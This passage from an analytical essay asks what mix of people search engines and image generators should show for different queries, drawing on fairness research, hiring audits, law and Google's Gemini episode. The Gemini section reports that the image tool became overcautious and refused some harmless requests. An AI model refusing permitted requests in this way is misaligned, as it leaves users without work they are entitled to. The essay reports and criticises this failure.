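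For the six applicants, this raises the women's share of exposure from 36% to 49%. A single ranking usually can't meet such a target exactly, so the system calculates how often each person should appear in each position and draws different rankings for different users. Another version of the rule applies to clicks instead of exposure.

When everyone is equally qualified, as in the example of 100 candidates, this standard and proportional display both give women 20% of the exposure. If the women's average relevance were half the men's, a proportional rule would still show two women in ten, but the merit rule would reduce their share of exposure to 11%. Neither rule aims to give equal shares to groups of unequal size.

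The merit rule appeals to anyone who thinks that claims belong to individuals. Singh and Joachims point out that a group can have its fair share while the people inside it don't, because the man ranked first still gets far more exposure than a man of almost equal merit two places below. Their method allows groups of one person, in which case each candidate gets exposure in proportion to merit and the gender mix is whatever results.

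Its weakness is how it measures merit. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a later method by Singh and Joachims also gives results only the exposure they "deserve" based on their relevance. But for job candidates, relevance means what employers want. In a footnote to their 2018 paper, Singh and Joachims concede that the men's tiny lead could come from 3% of employers being biased. Under their rule, the ranking wouldn't magnify that bias, but the bias would still count as merit. The standard is based on the "what you see is what you get" view, so anyone who thinks the scores are skewed has to correct them first.

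Later work still treats exposure as central but doubts that it is enough. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) prefers it to a yes-or-no measure of selection, since recruiters look mostly at the top of a list. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) argues for fairness in income instead, because the same exposure can bring in different amounts of money. An electrician who tops the results for changing light bulbs will earn less than one who tops them for rewiring houses. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) notes that users may leave a platform even when their exposure meets the fair target.

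### Hiring tools in 2025 and 2026

The most realistic recent evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the system recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could look at them or go straight to a manual search. Recruiters couldn't see names, photographs or gender.

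The researchers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the system's top recommendations, 0.81 for recruiters who ignored them and 0.85 for recruiters who looked at them and then searched for more. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, perhaps according to the type of job, so the system may not have caused the difference between the last two figures. The main comparison also includes everyone in the CV database, not just people qualified for each vacancy. If more of the vacancies were in fields where mostly men work, the ratio would be below 1 even if every recruiter were fair. When the researchers compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, women still did worse than men in 74 of them.

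Hiding gender from recruiters didn't produce parity, and it made parity harder to check. Jobindex had stopped asking for gender in 2021, so the researchers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. Any group target is hard to check without knowing who belongs to each group. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on search and recommendation and found that most systems that use gender recognise only two categories, which leaves nonbinary candidates out of the target.

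Employers now also use language models to screen applications, and the direction of the models' bias varies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.1 percentage points more often for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones, and it favoured male names. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male names. Most of them favoured Black or female names, by up to 3.0 points for race and 5.8 for gender.

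Other studies have found different results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once the prompt contained realistic context, but it also cites studies that found the opposite. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of over 360,000 résumés in which leading models scored Black men too low and Black women too high. Separate targets for race and gender could miss that pattern because the two errors partly cancel out.

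A fixed bonus for women would correct a model that favours men but worsen the bias of one that already favours women. A target based on the pool corrects bias in either direction. The target could have a large effect because people tend to defer to such tools. In another experiment that the same paper cites, participants followed a moderately biased system's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

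### Group targets in law

American law makes even a proportional target risky. A 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids employers from altering the results of employment tests because of race or sex. If a court treated a platform's ranking as a test of this kind, moving women up to meet a target could be illegal.

Guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, do cover groups, with a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Of the six lists in the table of 100 candidates, only the one with two women passes. With five women, the men's rate is a quarter of the women's. But a fair lottery would fail the test about two times in three, so the test makes sense only over many searches.

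European Union law leaves more room for targets in at least one area. A 2022 directive sets a target for large listed companies that the underrepresented sex hold 40% of non-executive director positions or 33% of all director positions. Candidates of that sex get priority only over equally qualified candidates, and the directive allows exceptions. It applies to board appointments and does not cover rankings on job sites.

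Rules for hiring software mostly require checks and don't prescribe a mix of candidates. Gao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk, which requires assessment and monitoring, and that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They also report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

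## Which conception fits which query?

No single mix of people suits every search, because people search for different reasons. Someone may want to know who holds a certain kind of job, need a picture for a slide, wonder how people looked in a particular year, or hope to find out whether the rash on their arm is hives. The right standard for the page depends on the searcher's purpose. (Searches for people to hire are different again, because the people in the results are competing for work.)

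### Facts, illustrations and history

Someone who searches for "who runs large companies" is asking about a population, so the page should represent that population. An official count of American chief executives is the wrong benchmark because it includes the heads of many small organisations, and the search specifies large companies. A page showing twenty people should therefore have one or two women, depending on whether it covers the largest companies in the world or in the United States. Showing ten women would answer the question wrongly, even if discrimination explains why so few women run these companies.

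Twenty portraits are a clumsy way to report a percentage, though. A line of text can give the exact figure, so the pictures can instead show some of the people who run these companies.

Most people who type "nurse" or "hand" just want a picture of one. If the comparison with a dictionary is right, the results for "nurse" don't have to match the make-up of the profession. Equal numbers are a sensible default for gender. For ethnicity, where no list of categories is obviously correct, a company would do better to aim for visible variety than for exact equality.

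The representative standard gives odd results for "hand". The reference population is everyone with hands, so the page would have to match the skin tones of the whole world or of the searcher's country. If it matched the country, people in Norway would see mostly light hands and people in Nigeria mostly dark ones, though a hand is the same thing in both places. Hardly anyone looks up "hand" to learn how common each skin tone is, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one mix to another. A page of only light hands is still bad, because it makes light skin look like the normal colour for a hand.

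The query "German soldier 1943" specifies a country and a year, so the results should show people who could have served in that army. Nearly all of them were white, but the army's millions of soldiers included a few thousand Indian volunteers, many of them former prisoners of war. A page of twenty results that matched the army's ethnic makeup would almost certainly include no Indians, though a page that included one would still be accurate. A page with equal numbers of white, Black, Latino and Asian soldiers would give a false picture of the war.

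A search engine can avoid that mistake by returning photographs from the period, since each shows somebody who was there. It risks making the mistake when it returns film stills, photographs of re-enactors or computer-generated pictures that publishers have given the same label.

### Searches that depend on the searcher's body

Hives are raised, itchy welts that usually look pink or red on light skin. On dark skin the redness is harder to see, and the welts may be the same colour as the surrounding skin or slightly darker. A woman with dark skin who compares her arm with twenty pictures of red welts on pale arms may wrongly conclude that she has something else.

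A woman searching for pictures of hives on skin like hers needs enough useful examples, and neither conception of diversity quite fits that need. If people with skin like hers are 5% of the population, a representative page of twenty pictures has one for her, which can't show how hives vary between mild and severe cases or between the arm and the face. Equal shares would give her more pictures, but she loses nothing if another group has twice as many as hers, so long as she has enough. The fitting standard is a minimum number of useful examples for everyone, which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues mean by inclusion.

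Suppose three good pictures are enough for each person, and people can use pictures of skin up to one step from their own on the ten-point scale that Gleason and colleagues used. Three pictures at each of tones 2, 5, 8 and 10 would then cover everyone. That takes twelve places, and the engine can fill the other eight with whichever pictures are clearest. This rule doesn't depend on how common each skin tone is. Dividing the scale more finely wouldn't change it either, provided people could still use the same pictures.

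Gleason and colleagues labelled results for 18 medical queries, including "covid patients", and found an average skin tone reliably lighter than the midpoint of the scale, as in every other category they studied. But they labelled only pictures with visible faces, so a close-up of hives on an arm wouldn't have counted, and they didn't report on skin conditions separately. Their results make a shortage of dark-skinned examples for "hives" plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

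An average is also the wrong measure for this kind of query. A page with twelve pictures at tone 2 and three at tone 10 has an average of only 3.6, yet someone with very dark skin would find three pictures to compare with their own arm. A page with every picture at tone 5 or 6 has an average near the midpoint but is no use to people at either end of the scale. An audit of medical searches should count the usable pictures for each group and report the lowest count.

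The query "haircut" is similar, except that the relevant attribute is hair texture. In both cases, the searcher's purpose indicates which categories matter, so the company doesn't need to settle on a general list of ethnic groups. Fashion was by far the largest category of open-ended people queries, so these searches may well outnumber searches for occupations, which researchers have studied far more. Gleason and colleagues point to Pinterest, which concentrated on fashion and beauty when it set out to diversify its search results and recommendations.

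### Five tests, in order

A company can turn these distinctions into a series of questions:

1. Does the query ask about proportions? If so, the page should match the population in question.
2. Is the trait part of what the searcher is asking for, or does a time or place in the query settle it? If so, the page should show people who have the trait and vary in other ways.
3. Does a picture's usefulness depend on the searcher's own body? If so, the page should have enough useful examples for everyone.
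4. Will viewers read the page as a sample? If so, that is a reason to match the population, or to tell viewers that the page doesn't.
5. Do the frequencies have unjust causes that the page would feed? If so, that is a reason to depart from them.

A yes to any of the first three questions normally settles which conception to use, while a yes to either of the last two is only a reason that someone has to weigh. If every answer is no, any reasonably varied page of results will do.

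Questions about the searcher's purpose come first because a company shouldn't answer a factual question falsely just because the truth is discouraging. They are also easier to answer. A dictionary is enough to settle whether "nun" specifies women, but it takes years of research to find out whether search results showing only male executives keep women out of business.

The tests apply to one attribute at a time. For "nun", gender is part of what the searcher wants, but age and ethnicity aren't. For "hives", skin tone matters a great deal and gender hardly matters. The table applies the tests to one attribute for each of five queries.

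| Query | Attribute | What decides the matter | Fitting page of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "who runs large companies" | Gender | The query asks about proportions | One or two women, with the exact share in words |
| "German soldier 1943" | Ethnicity | The place and year largely settle it | People who served in that army |
| "hives" | Skin tone | The searcher's own body | At least three usable pictures for everyone |
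| "student" | Age | The causes are mostly innocent | Mostly young people, with a few older ones |
| "CEO" | Gender | The last two tests conflict | Equal numbers, with the actual share in words |

"Student" is hard to settle with the dictionary comparison, but the last two tests handle it better. Most students are young for reasons that aren't unjust, so a page showing mostly young students does little to keep an injustice going. A few older students are still worth including, because they exist and because a fifty-year-old thinking of going back to university may be searching.

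The tests conflict for "CEO". Showing five or six women in twenty would match women's 28% share of chief executive jobs in the United States, which matters because some viewers will take the page as a sample of chief executives. But discrimination probably explains part of the shortage of women, and a page of mostly men may reinforce that discrimination, which is a reason to show ten women. The experiments on viewers' estimates suggest that showing ten would raise estimates of women's share by roughly 1.5 to 6 percentage points compared with showing five or six. Showing eight would reduce this effect to between 1 and 3 points.

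Eight is a defensible compromise, but ten with a printed figure seems better. Anyone who reads that women hold 28% of these jobs can correct a mistaken estimate. The figure is much less likely to change whom people picture when they hear "CEO", and Vlasceanu and Amodio's hiring experiment suggests that this mental picture can affect how they treat applicants. The case for ten would be weaker if hardly anyone read the figure, or if reading it made women seem out of place. A company could test this by showing the even page to some people with the figure and to others without it, then asking both groups about the job.

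The test about unjust causes doesn't always favour equal shares. Suppose a group makes up an eighth of the population but a third of prisoners, entirely because police and courts treat it more harshly. A page of twenty results for "prisoner" would include about seven members of the group if it matched the prison population, and five if it were divided equally among four groups. Without the harsh treatment, the right number would be two or three. Equal shares would remove only part of the distortion, because the group is small and nobody wants the role.

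A search engine will sometimes misclassify a query. A student writing an essay on the workforce may type "nurse" and mean "who are the nurses?", and the search engine can't tell this from the word alone. Treating a bare job title as a request for an illustration is still reasonable, because people who want figures can add a word such as "statistics". "CEO United States" is harder to classify. The user may have added the country only to exclude foreign executives, but it also makes people more likely to read the results as a sample of American CEOs, so the case for matching the real proportions is stronger than for "CEO" alone.

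### What the engine is for

The fourth and fifth tests assume that a search company should care how its pages affect viewers and society, and not everyone agrees with that. Coghlan and colleagues set out four roles that a search engine might play, adapting the bioethicists Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's models of how doctors can deal with patients. The roles run from doing exactly what the user says to guiding the user towards what is good for them or for others. The table describes each role and what it might mean for the query "CEO".

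| Role | What the engine does | Likely page for "CEO" |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Servant | Returns whatever matches the words of the query | Every picture with the label "CEO", in no particular order |
| Librarian | Uses context, such as location and past clicks, to infer what the user wants | The pictures that similar users have chosen |
| Journalist | Also gives a basic, balanced understanding and avoids prejudice | A more balanced mix of men and women |
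| Teacher | Also promotes deeper understanding and may hide poor material | A balanced mix, with an explanation of why women are rare in the job |

Only the Journalist's page follows an example in the paper, which mentions balancing gender and ethnicity in image results for "CEO" or "scientist". The others extend the same idea.

A Customer Servant can apply the first two tests only when the searcher spells everything out. It would return women for "female CEO" but might not recognise that "nun" already means a woman. A Librarian can apply the first three tests because they all concern what the searcher wants, but it has no reason to apply the other two. If most people who search for "CEO" click on men, a Librarian will show more men. Kay and colleagues found that people do tend to choose pictures of the gender that dominates a job. Someone who thinks search engines should be Librarians will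 therefore see a corrected "CEO" page as overreach, even if they accept all the evidence about its effects.

Coghlan and colleagues think that web search engines act as Librarians for most queries and as Journalists for a few, mainly very common ones. This may help explain why Feng and Shah found many more women for "CEO" than for "CEO United States", since a company that intervenes only in the most popular queries will miss longer versions of them.

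Choosing the Journalist's role doesn't determine how many women to show. "Balanced" could mean ten women in twenty results, or it could mean proportional, which is what critics of climate coverage wanted from newspapers. The role combines two aims, informing people accurately and not endorsing prejudice, and for the query "CEO" these conflict as the fourth and fifth tests do. Showing equal numbers of women and men with the actual percentage printed beside them serves both aims, and journalists regularly put a statistic next to a photograph.

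The main objection to the Journalist and the Teacher is that they are paternalistic. Coghlan and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when a search company could either show people the vaccine rumours they had asked for or rank those pages lower. They consider John Stuart Mill's principle that restricting liberty is justified only to prevent substantial harm to others. On this principle, serious misinformation during a pandemic can justify intervention, but preventing a small harm can't justify a large loss of freedom.

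By that standard, the harm from one skewed page of executives looks small. But correcting it also limits searchers' freedom less than in the pandemic case. A vaccine rumour is hard to find once the engine pushes it down, whereas someone who needs a picture of a chief executive can still pick from ten men and ten women. The correction does hinder searchers who want to see the pictures that publishers most often use, such as researchers studying stereotypes, but a company could offer them the uncorrected ranking.

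Search tools based on language models, such as Microsoft's Copilot, are closer to the Teacher. Coghlan and colleagues point out that these tools tend to give one answer at a time, which leaves out most of the available material. If the answer includes a single picture of a chief executive, no individual user sees a mix of men and women. Both conceptions could then apply only across many answers, with 28% of users seeing a woman under the representative conception and 50% under the egalitarian one. The text could easily mention the actual share, though.

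*What makes a good search engine?* (Coghlan, Spina and colleagues, 2025), a summary for general readers, says that no role is best and that people may prefer different roles for different purposes. That fits the variety of queries. A Librarian is enough for "German soldier 1943", "hives" requires a good Librarian, and only queries like "CEO" give much reason to want a Journalist. Open-ended queries about people are also rare, so a company could afford checks on them that would be too expensive for all its traffic.

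### Settings, filters and labels

A company could avoid choosing a role or a standard by letting each user set one, but Canca's objection in *Did You Find It on the Internet?* still applies because most people keep the default.

She is right that settings don't remove the decision, but they can reduce the harm of getting it wrong, to a degree that depends on the query. Someone who searches for "hives" knows what their own skin looks like, has a strong reason to use a skin-tone filter, and affects nobody else by using it. With a filter, the company also doesn't need to guess the person's skin tone from their search history or photographs. A Librarian might otherwise try to do this, and many people would resent it.

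A setting that switches "CEO" between equal and proportional shares has none of these advantages. Few searchers know or care which mix they get, so nearly all would see the default. The people most affected may be job applicants, who don't choose the settings of those who interview them. If the argument from unjust causes is correct, leaving the mix to each searcher is like letting each driver choose a speed limit. The company should therefore use the tests to choose the default.

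People can already filter results by typing an extra word such as "women" or "Black", but this leaves the extra work to those whom the default page doesn't suit. Buttons for skin tone or hair texture would reduce that work, but the same people would still have to do it. A good default page for "haircut" should therefore include enough examples for everyone.

Filters also depend on accurate labels. Among the people who labelled pictures for Gleason and colleagues, agreement (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) was over 0.8 for gender and age but only about 0.5 for skin tone. Labellers with darker skin also tended to choose darker skin-tone labels. Mistakes of this size matter less for a filter than for a quota, because a person looking for dark skin can skip a picture that doesn't fit.

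The simplest tool is a label stating the standard. The label for "CEO" could state that the page shows men and women in equal numbers, and add the actual share, the country and the year. The label for "who runs large companies" could state which companies the page covers. Labels wouldn't correct a badly chosen mix, but they would let people know whether to read the page as a sample, which the fourth test otherwise leaves them to guess.

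### Gemini and the cost of skipping a test

Applying one standard to every request has already caused problems for an image generator. In February 2024, Google added a feature for creating pictures of people to its Gemini app. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it seemed to refuse requests for white people. On 22 February, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that the company had paused the feature after critics including Elon Musk called it "woke".

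The next day, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and probably don't want to see only one ethnic group when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog. The tuning didn't account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

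In terms of the tests, Google applied a reasonable rule for illustrations without first checking whether the request had already determined the trait. Raghavan didn't say the rule aimed at equal shares, and a "range" of people is a looser goal. But equal shares would have failed in the same way, because a rule that guarantees every group a place on every page would put Black soldiers in pictures of Hitler's army.

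In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error. Each of their 756 test cases consisted of a historical event, a group of participants and the races or genders present. A language model proposed the events and labelled the participants using Wikipedia articles. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then asked image generators to depict each group, with and without an instruction to make the people diverse. They used software to classify the faces by gender and into seven racial categories.

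The table gives the researchers' results on race for OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3. Accuracy is the average share of the seven categories that the picture correctly included or left out. The last column shows their diversity measure as a number of categories.

| Request | Accuracy | Extra racial categories per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
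| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| A reminder that anyone can have the role, whatever their race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both diversity instructions reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but most of the measured error was present without them. With no instruction, the pictures were wrong about more than a third of the categories and showed too many groups. Some of this error is probably due to the software misclassifying faces, which would make even an accurate picture seem to contain extra groups.

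The rows with added facts matter most for choosing a standard. In this method, a language model adds information from Wikipedia about who took part to the request and keeps the diversity instruction. Accuracy rose above the level without any diversity instruction. A company can therefore ask for variety in general and still get historical requests mostly right if it first looks up who was there, which automates the second test. Relying on the language model's own knowledge worked less consistently, and with the reminder that anyone can have the role, it raised accuracy to only 60.9%.

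The results for gender were similar but need more caution. For one of the diversity instructions, the paper gives the same four scores for DALL-E 3 as for another generator, Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

Auditors can make the same mistake as Google. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) proposed a method for testing image generators that treats equal shares as fair unless the auditor specifies another target. That default is reasonable for "doctor", but an auditor who kept it for "German soldier 1943" would give the best score to a generator that showed each group equally often, which would be historically inaccurate.

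Equal shares are riskier in an image generator than in a search engine, because a generator can invent a soldier who could never have existed. A search engine that returns real photographs from 1943 can mislead people only through its selection. The Gemini episode is therefore good evidence against applying one mix to every request, but weaker evidence about how a search engine should select real photographs.

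### The American policy response

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that cited this kind of error. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says that a major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual requests truthfully and to prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

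The order applies only to federal purchases, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. It also defines a language model as one that produces text, although its first example is about pictures. The Office of Management and Budget partly filled this gap in December 2025, when Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies buying image generators to use its guidance on language models "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. For language models, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, resources for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for the hidden instructions that guide a model's answers and for the results of bias tests. The guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

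The standard contract terms have since moved away from the order's language. In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations objected that a draft from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, required "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how to measure them. The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the government can run its own tests for bias. The terms cover products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of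 AI Contract Clause*. They don't set rules for the image results that the public sees.

The order and the tests agree on historical requests. The order's exception for judgments that users request or can readily see also leaves room for settings and labels. A novelist who asks for a Black Viking can have one, and a company that openly states a page's standard on the page could argue that it isn't hiding a judgment.

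This leaves open what to show for the query "doctor". A single picture of a doctor is accurate whether it shows a woman or a man. Accuracy becomes an issue only across many pictures, and then somebody has to choose a reference population or decide not to use one. The order opposes practices including "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read literally, that would cover raising women's share of the pictures to match their share of the profession, as well as raising it to half. But leaving the output alone wouldn't guarantee accuracy, because generators learn from published pictures, which may show too few women.
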